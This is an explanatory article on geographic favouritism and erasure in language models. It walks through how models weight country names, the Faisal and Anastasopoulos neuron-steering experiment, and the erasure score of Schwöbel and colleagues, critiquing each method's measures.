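# Geographic favouritism in pretrained language models: what it means and how it differs from geographic fairness

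## How a language model comes to name one country rather than another

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them to write stories, look things up and draft school exercises, so it matters which places appear in the output. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models cite places, events and cultural products from the United States more often than those of any other country, even when the question is not in English. Such a tendency is called geographic favouritism. *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models* (Faisal and Anastasopoulos, 2022) defines it as the over-amplification of certain countries in a model's predictions or generated text.

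Saying that a model names a country too often implies a standard for how often it should, and researchers do not agree on one. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly how a model comes to name a country.

### The unfinished sentence

To continue the words "I live in", a language model gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, rather than looking up an answer. These probabilities add up to one and are spread across words like "a" and "the", cities like London, and countries like Canada and Pakistan. Keeping only the countries and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one gives a distribution over countries. The model has this distribution even if it never outputs a country's name.

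Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, worked this out for 127 countries. If c is the opening text and x a country, their formula is

p(x | c) = p(c, x) / Σ p(c, x′)

where p(c, x) is the probability of the whole sentence "I live in x" and the sum runs over all 127 candidates. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, rated "I live in Canada" nine times as likely as "I live in Pakistan". Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers as Canada.

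### Names in pieces

A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are strings of characters that occur often in text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. In the models that Schwöbel and colleagues examined, "Uganda" is split into three tokens, "U", "g" and "anda". The probability of the name is the probability of "U" after "I live in", times that of "g" after "I live in U", times that of "anda" after "I live in Ug". If these probabilities were, say, 2%, 5% and 90%, the probability of "Uganda" would be 0.09%. Using the first token alone would give 2%, most of which comes from other words that start with "U". The problem is worse with "United", which begins the names of several countries. If a country has more than one name, the probabilities of its names are added together, as with "UK" and "United Kingdom".

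Multiplying the probabilities of a name's tokens is the ordinary way to get the probability of the whole name, and in a perfect model it would not put longer names at a disadvantage. But Schwöbel and colleagues note that names split into several tokens tend to get lower probabilities. This must be partly because those names are rarer, since tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) tend to split rare names. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks in text. Country names that were a single token for BERT occurred about 75,000 times on average in its training text, while names of four or more tokens, such as Eswatini, occurred about 4,300 times. Mentions also rose closely with a country's gross domestic product (a correlation of 0.82), so the countries whose names are split are mostly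 poor.

*How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) describes two subtler sources of error. The first is that GPT-type tokenisers mark where a word begins but not where it ends. If a vocabulary spelled Nigeria as "Niger" plus "ia", the probability of "Niger" would include every case in which the text goes on to "Nigeria", making Niger look more likely than it is. To correct for this, one multiplies by the probability that a new word starts after the last piece and divides by the same quantity for the position just before the name. The second is that different token sequences can spell the same string, such as "U" and "ganda" or "U", "g" and "anda", and strictly one should add up the probabilities of them all. When Pimentel and Meister applied their correction to two earlier linguistic studies, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts,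 but the studies' conclusions did not change. Errors of this size are probably too small to cast doubt on a ninefold gap between Canada and Pakistan, but they could matter for small countries, where all the probabilities are tiny.

### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. If "France" often follows "in" in the collection, the model learns to give "France" a higher probability after "in". The procedure does not take a country's population into account.

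Web text is very uneven by place. Common Crawl, a public archive behind many training collections, gathered 29.70% of its 2026 pages from European country domains such as .de and .fr, 8.89% from Asian ones, 2.97% from South American ones and 0.61% from African ones. The North American figure of 1.59% is misleadingly low because American sites mostly use .com. Together, .com and .net hold 44.95% of the pages, and neither indicates location. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) combined several clues in each web address and could assign a region to 25.61% of 30.9 billion documents. The amount of text still differed between regions by a factor of more than a hundred.

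Language narrows the range of training text further. In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English and 6.0% were in Spanish, the next most common language, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Developers have often used a higher share of English in training than is found on the web. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite shares of about 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, two models whose makers disclosed the figure. *Alignment Debt* (2025) traces the gaps in training text to who publishes online and in which languages. It notes that North America and Western Europe account for a large share of the Wikipedia articles that have a location, and much of Africa for very few.

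When a language model completes the sentence "I live in", the countries mentioned in its training pages influence the answer more directly than where those pages come from. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted these mentions in the training text of OLMo-2, a model family whose makers published all of its data. China appears 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. A few of the 215 countries and territories are mentioned very often and the great majority rarely, as is usual for words in English. France has roughly a third of Brazil's population but three times its mentions, or about ten times as many per inhabitant.

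Chan and colleagues also studied how such counts affect a model's answers. They trained small models from scratch and asked them at intervals which of two countries was larger, such as France or Brazil. Early on, the models chose whichever country they had met more often in training. Later they chose whichever came first or last in the question, and they learned to answer correctly only with enough practice material. The researchers then repeated the training on text that mentioned all countries roughly equally. The early phase became much weaker, which is good evidence that the counts cause it. Even late in training on ordinary text, the models did better on pairs where the correct country was also the more frequent one. OLMo-2 went through the phases in the same order at up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although nobody has rerun the training with equal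 counts at that size. Choosing the larger of two countries is a narrow task. For the open question of where "I" live, Schwöbel and colleagues found that the probabilities of one model, GPT-NeoX, were close to the mention counts in its training text, and they present this as a correlation.

### From probabilities to text

A base model is a language model that has had only pretraining. It treats any prompt, meaning the text it is given, as the start of a document. If the prompt is "Where should I set my novel?", the model may well continue with three more questions, as a page from a writers' forum would. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on sample conversations and on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The result is a post-trained model, and practically every public chatbot is one. A test that suits a base model may tell us nothing about the chatbot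 made from it. For example, a chatbot asked where it lives is likely to reply that it is a computer program instead of naming a country.

Post-training could in principle even out a geographic lean from pretraining, but the little public information about post-training data does not suggest that this happens by itself. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public post-training datasets for words that differ between American and British English, and 76% of the 28.9 million hits were American forms. American forms were also more common in all six pretraining collections they checked. However, these counts cover only spelling and vocabulary, and a text in American English can be about any country.

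The software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. It can always take the most probable token. It can sample, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that a country with a 2% probability comes up about twice in a hundred tries. Or it can draw only from the few most probable tokens. These methods can widen a skew already in the probabilities. They also make a single answer poor evidence of the distribution, so one has to run the same prompt many times.

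### Counting countries in text

Researchers can read the probabilities directly when they have access to them, as with open models. Many commercial chatbots do not provide the full list, and a story or lesson plan has no single point where the country appears. In these cases, researchers can generate many texts and count the countries named in them.

The simplest way to count mentions of a country is to search for its name and all the variants. This takes little enough computation to run over a whole training collection, but it miscounts whenever a name has a second meaning. Georgia is also an American state, Jordan a first name, and Turkey a bird. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that "China" is the most frequent country name in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of images from the web. Only 23% of the images captioned with that word show a person, and some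 of the others may show porcelain.

Searching for country names also misses any text that evokes a country without naming it, such as "After her shift at the Toyota plant in Kentucky, Maria drove to Paris for the Frida Kahlo exhibition." To catch such cases, Faisal and Anastasopoulos used a method they had developed with Yinkai Wang in *Dataset Geography* (2021). A program first finds the named entities in a text, such as people, firms and places. It then matches each to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and picks a country from the entry using a rule that depends on the type of entity. The program would assign Toyota to Japan, Kentucky to the United States and Kahlo to Mexico. It would probably assign Paris to France, which would be wrong if Maria was driving to Paris, Kentucky.

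Some entities have no single correct country (Marie Curie could count for Poland or France), but much of the resulting error can average out in a large sample. Bias in the database is more serious because it does not average out. Faisal and Anastasopoulos acknowledge that Wikidata is somewhat biased towards western countries. If a singer from Lima has no entry and an equally prominent singer from Leeds has one, only the singer from Leeds is counted, and the model looks more western than its text is.

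### Two kinds of harm and two questions

The usual vocabulary for why a lopsided count might matter comes from Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach, who in 2017 divided the harms of automated systems into two kinds, as *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) recounts. One kind, representational harm, occurs when a system demeans a group or leaves it out. Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to countries. They took Wikipedia sentences that mention a country, hid the name and had BERT predict it. BERT succeeded in 42% of cases for frequently mentioned countries and 26% for rarely mentioned ones. Several countries often fit the blank, which makes the task hard but does not obviously explain the gap. For "The poorest country in the world is", BERT predicted China, India and Brazil.

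An allocative harm occurs when a group gets less of some good, such as money or jobs. Schwöbel and colleagues give the example of an automated system that disproportionately denies bank loans to one group. A geographic version would be a system that turns down applicants born in Pakistan more often than equally solvent applicants born in Canada. This harm can occur without anyone reading a sentence about Pakistan.

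A chatbot that gives worse answers to people in some countries fits neither description neatly. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists information among the goods that a system can distribute badly, which would make poor answers an allocative harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) follows a later scheme with a third category, quality of service, which fits poor answers better.

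How often a language model names, assumes or writes about each country is a separate question from how well it serves users from different countries. A model might rarely mention Uganda unprompted and still give a nurse in Kampala excellent help with a dosage calculation. Another might complete "I live in" with Uganda at exactly the right rate but be unable to tell a user there which minibus goes to the hospital.

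## The original definition of geographic favouritism and the experiment behind it

The term comes from a paper that Faisal and Anastasopoulos posted in December 2022 and presented at a workshop on multilingual models a year later. The paper grew out of *Dataset Geography*, in which they and Wang counted how often countries came up in question-answering datasets used to test models. In four of these datasets, a country's gross domestic product (GDP) alone explained 51% to 56% of the variation in how often it came up, while population alone explained 27% to 40%. Faisal and Anastasopoulos suspected that the text models write would show a similar pattern, and designed an experiment to test this.

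### The definition

The paper's results section defines "geopolitical favouritism" as the over-amplification of certain countries, giving "countries with higher GDP, geopolitical stability, military strength etc" as examples. A question-and-answer appendix defines "geographic favouritism" in the same words, adds that it occurs in a model's predictions or generated text, and treats "geographic bias" as a synonym. The appendix also defines "geographic fairness", which concerns how useful a model is to people of different origins, not how often it names a country.

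The definition uses the word "over-amplification" without saying what the model's output is compared with. The experiment compares it with recent news, which Faisal and Anastasopoulos chose partly because the models could not have trained on it. The experiment therefore does not test the obvious reading of "over-amplification", that a model names the United States more often than its training text does. A model that faithfully reproduced a very skewed training collection could still show favouritism by their measure.

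The definition also leaves open which countries count as "certain countries". Wealth, stability and military strength are examples, not conditions, so a model that kept mentioning Luxembourg would meet the definition. The three properties also don't always occur together. Russia, one of the countries the models named most, had a strong military in 2022 but had just invaded Ukraine and was hardly stable. The experiment does not separate these properties.

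The last part of the definition, "prediction or text generation", covers both the probabilities a model assigns and the text it generates. Schwöbel and colleagues measured the probabilities with their "I live in" test, while Faisal and Anastasopoulos measured only the text.

### Finding a country's neurons

Faisal and Anastasopoulos wanted to know which parts of a model are responsible for geographic favouritism, which they could not have learned just by prompting models and counting the countries in the output. They therefore used a technique from *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021). A language model consists of layers of neurons, small units that each compute a number for every token the model reads. Some neurons reliably give higher numbers when a text contains a certain concept, such as birds. Suau and colleagues call these the concept's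 expert units. Holding the expert units for "bird" at the values they usually have when a text mentions birds makes the model start to write about birds, even if the prompt is unrelated.

Finding the expert units for a country requires sentences that mention it and sentences that do not. Faisal and Anastasopoulos took theirs from Google News, which let them choose the date, language and country of publication. For each country, they collected 100 sentences that mention it and 300 that do not, repeating sentences when fewer than 100 mentioned it. They built 21 collections, each from a different country's news, such as American news in English and Bangladeshi news in Bengali. Ten more were altered copies of the American collection, including eight translations. Each collection covers 43 to 69 countries.

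They then ran the sentences through a model and gave each neuron a score called average precision. To score a neuron for India, they sorted the 400 sentences for India by the highest number the neuron produced anywhere in each. At every sentence that mentions India, they calculated what share of the sentences up to and including that one mention it. The average of these shares is the neuron's average precision. If only three sentences mentioned India and they ranked first, second and fourth, the shares would be 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision about 0.92. In the actual set, 100 sentences mention India, so a neuron would score 1 if those 100 ranked first and about 0.25 if the order were random. The highest-scoring neurons in each layer, for instance the top 10 or 50, are India's expert units.

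### Generating the text

The next step was to have the model write while those neurons were held in place. In the notation of Suau and colleagues, the intervention is

z_m := E[z_m | b = 1] for every neuron m in Q_k

where z_m is the output of neuron m, b = 1 marks the sentences that mention the country, and Q_k is the set of its top k expert units. In other words, each expert unit gives its average value for sentences about India, whatever the model is actually reading.

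The prompt named a second country. For example, the researchers might keep the units for China on and start the text with "In USA". They used six templates in each language, such as "In Peru,", "Peru is known for" and "Yesterday Peru". They wanted to see whether the model would then write about the country whose units were on (the steered country), the country in the prompt, or a third country.

For each of 67 steered countries, Faisal and Anastasopoulos picked five templates at random, filled each with all 67 country names, and kept five sentences per prompt. This gave 67 × 5 × 67 × 5 = 112,225 sentences for each model and news collection. They did this for GPT-2 in English and for BLOOM in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Korean and Russian. They examined the neurons of a third model, mGPT, but did not analyse its text.

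Finally, the program from *Dataset Geography* matched the people, places and organisations in the sentences to countries. It assigns people to each country where they were born, died or held citizenship, so Albert Einstein counts for both Germany and the United States. This raises the count of any country that many famous people have moved to.

### The countries that came up

The generated text contained entities from 246 countries and territories, and about 11.5% of all entities were American. If each sentence had named only the country in its prompt, each of the 67 countries would have had about 1.5%. The table shows the ten most frequent countries in the news sentences and in the generated text. The last two columns instead show the countries whose expert units overlap most with those of other countries.

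| Rank | News sentences | GPT-2 text | BLOOM text | GPT-2 neurons | BLOOM neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States | United States | Serbia | Sweden |
| 2 | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | France | Poland | Hungary |
| 3 | France | China | India | Bulgaria | Slovenia |
| 4 | China | India | United Kingdom | Slovakia | Greece |
| 5 | Ukraine | France | China | Sweden | Slovakia |
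| 6 | Russia | Canada | Russia | Peru | Poland |
| 7 | Germany | Russia | Japan | Latvia | Argentina |
| 8 | Spain | Australia | South Korea | Hungary | Colombia |
| 9 | Australia | Japan | Germany | Argentina | Brazil |
| 10 | Japan | Israel | Spain | Tanzania | Turkey |

Faisal and Anastasopoulos report that the ten most frequent countries in the generated text are all among the 16 most powerful in the world. They cite World Population Review's page on the *most powerful countries*, which takes its ranking from the magazine U.S. News & World Report. The claim is right for GPT-2 in U.S. News & World Report's *Best Countries 2022* (2022), where the lowest-ranked of the model's ten countries, Australia, is 16th. It is slightly wrong for BLOOM, whose ten countries include Spain, ranked 19th in that list and 18th in U.S. News & World Report's *Best Countries 2021* (2021).

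A bigger problem is that nine of the ten countries in the news column are also in the top 16. The news sentences resemble the power ranking as closely as BLOOM's text does, so the resemblance is not evidence that BLOOM amplified anything. The ranking also measures opinion rather than military or economic strength. In 2022, U.S. News & World Report asked 17,991 people which countries they associated with descriptions such as "strong military" and "politically influential". The magazine's introduction, quoted in The Jewish Press (2023), describes powerful countries as the ones that "consistently dominate news headlines". Such a ranking makes it hard to tell whether the models' text reflects how powerful countries are or only how famous they are.

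The main evidence for favouritism is therefore the comparison of shares. In every language, the top ten countries had a larger share of the entities in the generated text than in the news sentences. Faisal and Anastasopoulos also compared the skewness of the two sets of counts, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. With n_i as the number of entities from country i, n̄ as the average over countries and s as the standard deviation, the formula is

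skewness = average of (n_i − n̄)³ / s³

Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and large when a few countries have far more entities than the rest. Five countries with 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 entities have a skewness of 1.5. The generated text was more skewed than the news in every language except Korean.

Skewness is a weak measure for this purpose. It doesn't depend on which countries are named most, so a model that mostly names Luxembourg could get the same value as one that mostly names the United States. It also depends on how many rarely named countries are on the list. If we add five countries with no mentions to the five above, the skewness rises from 1.5 to 2.3, although the text has not changed. More than 100,000 generated sentences are likely to include a larger number of rarely named countries than a few thousand news sentences, which could explain some of the difference in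 skewness unless the researchers used the same list of countries for both. The top-ten share is better evidence because it is less sensitive to the length of the list.

The third measure, the representation score, compares the influence of the steered country with that of the country in the prompt. For each of the 67 × 67 pairs, Faisal and Anastasopoulos found the three countries named most often in the sentences. They then counted how often these included the steered country, the country in the prompt, or any of the ten most frequent countries overall. Suppose the units for Argentina are on, the prompt is "In Colombia," and the sentences mostly name the United States, Colombia and Mexico. This pair would add one each to the scores for the prompt and the top ten, but nothing to the score for the steered country.

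The top ten countries scored highest in every language, and the country named in the prompt usually came second. The steered country generally had less influence, although it did well in Hindi. The top ten's lead was almost inevitable, because that category has ten chances to match while the others have one each, and its members are by definition the countries that come up most in the text. The order of the other two is more informative, because each is a single country and every country takes each role equally often. That order suggests that naming a country in the prompt affects the text more than adjusting the neurons does.

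### Neighbouring countries share neurons

The results from the neurons were very different from those from the text. Faisal and Anastasopoulos used the Jaccard similarity to measure how much two countries' expert units overlap. This is the number of units the two countries share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. If India and Pakistan have 50 units each and share 20, the similarity is 20/80, or 0.25. The researchers used these similarities to link the countries into a network and ran an algorithm that finds clusters in it.

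BLOOM's network looked a lot like a map, with Latin American, African and European countries mostly in separate groups. Bangladesh, India and Pakistan were grouped together, as were Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which are far apart but share a language and much history.

To put a number on this, Faisal and Anastasopoulos devised the neighbourhood score. Let N_c be the countries that are linked to country c in the network and also border it in reality, by land or sea. The score of c is

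n(c) = |N_c| + Σ |N_j|

where |N_c| is the number of countries in N_c and the sum runs over each country j in it. Suppose the network links Peru to Chile, Colombia and Sweden. Two of these border Peru. If Chile's real neighbours in the network are Peru and Argentina, and Colombia's only one is Peru, then Peru's score is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. (The formula counts Peru itself again on the way back from Chile and Colombia, which is odd but applies to all countries.) Adding up the scores of all countries gives the score of the network.

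With the American news in English, about half of the countries in all three models were connected to real neighbours within two steps. When the researchers translated the same sentences into Russian, Greek or Korean, mGPT and BLOOM scored less than half as well as they did in English or French. Because the content was the same, the difference must come from the language, the translation or the models' handling of it.

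The map could come from the news rather than the model. Articles about Pakistan often mention India, so a neuron that reacts to the word "India" would help identify articles about either country. Faisal and Anastasopoulos tested something close to this by hiding the other names in the American sentences. The network became no less geographical, and mGPT's score went up. They also tried random, incoherent text that kept the difference between sentences with and without the country's name. BLOOM's score hardly changed, but mGPT's dropped sharply. In BLOOM, then, the country's name may be enough to produce the pattern, and the content of the news seems to matter little.

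In the American collection, the 300 sentences that didn't mention the country came from other topics, such as cars and sport, while in the other collections they came from news about other countries. English-language news from outside the United States produced networks that reflected geography much less, which Faisal and Anastasopoulos attribute to the choice of contrasting sentences. This is a problem for the method, because how clearly the geographic pattern appears depends on the researchers' material as well as on the model.

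The countries with the most links in these networks are mostly small or medium-sized. Of the 30 places in the three models' top tens, only one, China's in mGPT, goes to a country in the top 16 of the 2022 power ranking. Faisal and Anastasopoulos conclude that the models encode which countries are close to each other, but that favouritism almost always "overshadows" this knowledge when the models generate text.

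The contrast between neurons and text is weaker than it looks, because the two lists are based on different measures. A country has many links if it shares neurons with many others, so a country that the model distinguishes sharply, perhaps because it came up so often in training, might have few. The United States could therefore be missing from the neuron lists because it is prominent in the model. Suau and colleagues also found that switching expert units off does not remove a concept from a model's text. The units can make the model write about a concept, but they are evidently not the only place where the model stores it.

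### What the comparison with news can show

The experiment cannot show that the models name powerful countries more often than real news does, because its main comparison is with news collections that contain 100 sentences for every country, however often real newspapers write about it. If the United States got 20% of all country mentions in the world's news and Peru got 0.2% (invented figures), both would still start with 100 sentences in the collection. A model whose text matched the real news exactly would then look heavily biased towards the United States.

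It can show, more narrowly, how much the model tends to bring the same few countries into text about other places. The prompts are balanced too, with each of the 67 countries appearing equally often, so if the model mentioned only the countries in its prompts, its mentions would be spread evenly. The more a few countries dominate, the more often the model is adding them to text about somewhere else. Journalists also do this, and may have good reason to, such as when they mention China in an article about Peruvian copper. The news sentences give some idea of how often journalists do it, and by this standard the models did it more.

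Spain, for example, is not on the researchers' list of 69 countries, so it had no news sentences of its own and no prompts, yet it reached the top ten in both the news and BLOOM's text. Its place in BLOOM's top ten may be partly because the model sometimes switched languages. About 5.85% of BLOOM's sentences were in a different language from the prompt. When the units for Argentina were on and the prompt was the English phrase "In Colombia,", more than half of the sentences continued in Spanish.

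Even the narrower comparison is slightly uneven. Every news sentence chosen for Peru mentions Peru, but a generated sentence such as "In Peru, the rainy season starts in November" mentions it only in the prompt. If the program counted only the text the model added, this sentence would count for no country, and the share of the top ten would go up. Faisal and Anastasopoulos do not specify whether they counted the prompt.

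In their appendix, they accept a related objection, that models trained on web text cannot be expected to write like journalists. They reply that they wanted to see whether the distribution the models had learned is skewed and whether it resembles the real world, and that news was the closest source they could get with limited resources. This is a reasonable answer about the type of text, but it does not address the balancing, which would be a problem even if the models wrote just like journalists.

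### The effects of steering and selection

The models wrote all of this text with some of their neurons held at artificial values, and the paper reports no comparison with text from the untouched models, so it is hard to know how much of the concentration would appear in ordinary use. Steering can also damage the text. When Suau and colleagues held 200 units for "bird" in a larger version of GPT-2, the output became the word "bird" repeated over and over. Faisal and Anastasopoulos used GPT-2 medium, where ten units in each of the 24 layers would already make 240. Their published examples from BLOOM include a sentence about Colombia with "regular royalties on a $27,800 per fee,800 day". A program can still find countries in such sentences, but they are poor evidence of how a model normally writes.

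Sentence selection may have added to the skew. For each prompt, the researchers kept the five sentences with the lowest perplexity, meaning those most probable under the model. Names that appear often in a model's training data tend to get higher probabilities, so this step probably favours well-known countries. Running the same count on a random sample of the sentences would have shown how large the effect is.

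The number of sentences also makes the experiment look bigger than it is. With six templates and 67 countries, there are at most 402 different prompts in each language. Since the steered country often had little influence, many of the 112,225 sentences are close to repeated samples from the same prompts. Faisal and Anastasopoulos note that they generated a large pool of text from a small number of examples. They also acknowledge that whole countries are a crude unit, and that computing costs limited them to 69 countries and 13 languages, with text generated in only eight of those languages.

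### Old models and no users

All three models were small even in 2022. GPT-2 medium has about 345 million parameters, and the version of BLOOM used has 560 million, compared with 176 billion for the full model. They are also base models, not chatbots. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared base and post-trained models from seven developers and found that post-training moved the output towards the developer's own country or region in six cases. That study is about preferences between countries, not how often a model names them, but it shows that post-training can change a geographic lean considerably.

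The general direction of the 2022 result has held up better than its details. *Evaluation of Geographical Distortions in Language Models* ran different tests on ten widely used models and also found that Western countries were over-represented. The bias toward Western countries is therefore unlikely to be purely a product of steering neurons.

The experiment did not measure whether anyone was worse off. Faisal and Anastasopoulos motivate it with the example of a Spanish speaker in Peru who wants text that fits the local context, but nobody used the generated sentences for a task or judged how useful they were.

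## Erasure: countries that are named too rarely

The probabilities that a model gives to the world's countries add up to one, so if some countries get more than their share, others must get less. A year after Faisal and Anastasopoulos looked at the countries that came up most, Schwöbel and colleagues looked at the ones that came up least. They call the problem geographical erasure, meaning that a model gives a country a much lower probability than you would expect from a real-world figure such as its population.

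Schwöbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that every deficit implies an excess elsewhere. They measure only the deficit because they think it is more likely to do harm. Part of their reasoning is that people publish generated text on the web and developers train new models on it, so a country that today's models leave out could become even rarer in future training data. This is plausible, but the same feedback loop would also make over-represented countries more common, so it is a weak reason for measuring only the deficit. A better reason is that failing to recognise that a group exists is itself a representational harm. It is harder to say who suffers when a model mentions France too often, apart from the countries it mentions less as a result.

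### The erasure set and the score

The measure needs two numbers for each country x. One is p_true(x), the share the country ought to have, and the other is p(x), the share the model gives it. The erasure set contains every country for which

p_true(x) / p(x) > r

where r is a threshold greater than one. With r = 3, a country is in the set if the model gives it less than a third of its true share. The number of countries in the set is already a simple measure of erasure. To capture how badly the model under-predicts them, Schwöbel and colleagues define a score:

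ER^r = Σ p_true(x) · log( p_true(x) / p(x) )

where the sum runs only over the countries in the erasure set. Here is the calculation for an invented world of four countries, with r = 3 and natural logarithms.

| Country | True share | Predicted share | True ÷ predicted | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | none |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | none |
| C | 0.15 | 0.04 | 3.75 | 0.20 |
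| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 0.08 |

Countries C and D are in the erasure set, and the score is about 0.28. The model under-predicts D by the larger factor, but C adds more to the score because it has three times as many people. Schwöbel and colleagues intended this. They use ratios so that small countries count at all, and weight each ratio by the country's true share because under-predicting a large country affects more people.

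Adding up the same expression for all four countries gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Country A contributes −0.20 and country B 0.12, which brings the total to about 0.20. The erasure score is therefore one part of the KL divergence, but it can be larger than the total, as it is here, because over-predicted countries contribute negative amounts.

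The score depends heavily on r. As r approaches zero, the set grows to include every country and the score becomes the KL divergence. If r is very large, the set is empty and the score is zero. Schwöbel and colleagues chose 3 because it was the whole number that brought the score closest to the KL divergence for every model they tested. They say themselves that this is a matter of mathematical convenience, and it gives no reason to regard a country with 30% of its share as erased and one with 40% as safe. They point out that a legal standard could supply the threshold instead. Under American hiring guidance, a group's selection rate is substantially different if it is below 80% of another's, which would correspond to r = 1.25. With that threshold, B would join the set and the score would rise to 0.40.

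The erasure score can stay the same when favouritism falls, and it can be zero even when a model favours one country. Suppose the model lowered A from 0.75 to 0.55 and raised B from 0.20 to 0.40. Country A would no longer be much over-predicted, but the score would still be 0.28 because the model's predictions for C and D would not have changed. Now suppose four countries have equal true shares of 0.25, and a model gives one of them 0.70 and the others 0.10 each. The first country gets almost three times its share, but the others are under-predicted by a factor of only 2.5, so the erasure set is empty and the score is zero.

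### Ten models and 127 countries

Schwöbel and colleagues tested ten base models available in 2023, ranging from 117 million to 20 billion parameters: GPT-2 in four sizes, GPT-Neo in three, GPT-NeoX, and two open reproductions of Meta's LLaMA. Because these models learned mainly from English text, the researchers took each country's share of the world's English speakers as its true share, using a Wikipedia list that covers 127 countries. Such figures are often self-reported, and they count fluent speakers together with people who know only some English. The list also omits a number of countries, mostly in central Africa, so the test cannot detect their erasure.

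A single prompt could give an odd result because of its wording. The researchers therefore asked ChatGPT to rephrase "I am from", kept 16 versions such as "I grew up in" and "My home country is", and varied the subject with words like "she", "they" or "my aunt". This produced 955 prompts. The score was above zero for every wording, although its size varied. For most of their results, they averaged the predicted shares over all the prompts before calculating the score. This gives a lower figure than averaging the 955 scores, because a country named too rarely with one wording may be named more often with another.

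Of the 127 countries, 105 were not in any model's erasure set, 17 were in the sets of some models, and five were in the sets of all ten: Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers as Canada, but GPT-2 favoured Canada by a factor of nine, so its ratio was off by a factor of about 35.

The 105 countries may still have been named less than their full share, since a country stays out of the set as long as it gets a third of that share. The agreement between the ten models is also weaker evidence because they belong to only a few families, and GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. Model size made little difference to the score, which suggests that even small models pick up whatever causes the deficit.

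*Evaluation of Geographical Distortions in Language Models* similarly reports that the models it tested under-represented several regions of Africa, eastern Europe and the Middle East. It adds that the regions most at risk of natural disasters are often poorly covered, which could matter if aid agencies use such models to sort reports during a crisis.

### Comparing the models with their training text

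Schwöbel and colleagues suspected that the models' output reflected their training text. To check, they counted how often the Pile mentions each country, giving more weight to the parts that were repeated more often in training. The score works with any two distributions, so they could compare the population, the Pile and the largest model, GPT-NeoX, with one another.

| Distribution treated as true | Distribution compared with it | Erasure score |
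|---|---|---|
| English speakers | GPT-NeoX | 0.46 |
| English speakers | Country mentions in the Pile | 0.46 |
| Country mentions in the Pile | GPT-NeoX | 0.08 |

GPT-NeoX's country predictions are as far from the countries' shares of population as its training text is, and they are much closer to the training text. Most of the severe under-prediction therefore seems to be copied from the training text rather than amplified by the model.

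The third score is not zero, however, so the model must have given at least one country less than a third of its share of the mentions. Such countries must together have no more than about 7% of all mentions, because each adds at least log 3, or about 1.1, times its true share to the score, and the total is only 0.08. The score does not measure milder cases. If GPT-NeoX gave each of fifty countries only half of its share of the mentions, they would add nothing to the score. Ruling that out would require the full KL divergence between the Pile and the model, or a lower threshold.

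### Training a model to name countries in proportion

Developers can train a model to reduce the score, which makes it more practical than a simple count of erased countries. Schwöbel and colleagues did this with the smallest GPT-2 by adjusting only its bias terms, the constants that the model adds at various points in its calculations. These are a small fraction of its parameters, so the rest of what the model had learned stayed in place.

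After five passes through the training prompts, the average score on held-out prompts fell from 0.61 to under 0.01. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, where lower is better, rose by about 5%, from 24.7 to 25.9. The training carried over well to prompts with new pronouns but less well to prompts with new verbs, such as "reside in" instead of "live in".

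They also tried to make the model match the share of English speakers for every country, including those outside the erasure set. This worked too, but perplexity rose by almost 20%. A much simpler remedy is to change the temperature, which makes all of a model's probabilities more even or more extreme, but the best temperature they found lowered the score only from 0.57 to 0.56. This is unsurprising because temperature changes how far apart the countries are but not their order, so Pakistan would still be behind Canada at any setting.

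The fine-tuned model learned how often to name each country in one kind of sentence. The researchers did not check whether it also mentioned Uganda more often in stories or news summaries, and there is no reason to expect that it gained any information about Uganda. Someone could easily get a good score this way without changing much that a user would notice.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published an erasure score for a model released after 2023. One obstacle is that when a chatbot's probabilities are not public, researchers have to count its answers instead, which takes a very large sample for small countries. Eswatini, for example, has about 0.015% of the world's population. A chatbot that named countries exactly in proportion to population would name it about once in 7,000 answers, so its absence from a few hundred answers would not show erasure.

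In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o vague questions on seven topics, including food, festivals, landmarks and sport. One was "My friend is a chef, what dishes can I recommend to them?" They used a large catalogue of items such as dishes, buildings and athletes to count how many answers included something from each of 29 countries. Something American appeared in 63% of Gemini's answers and something Indian in 33%. Nigeria and Armenia were each represented in 3%, although Nigeria has roughly 75 times as many people as Armenia.

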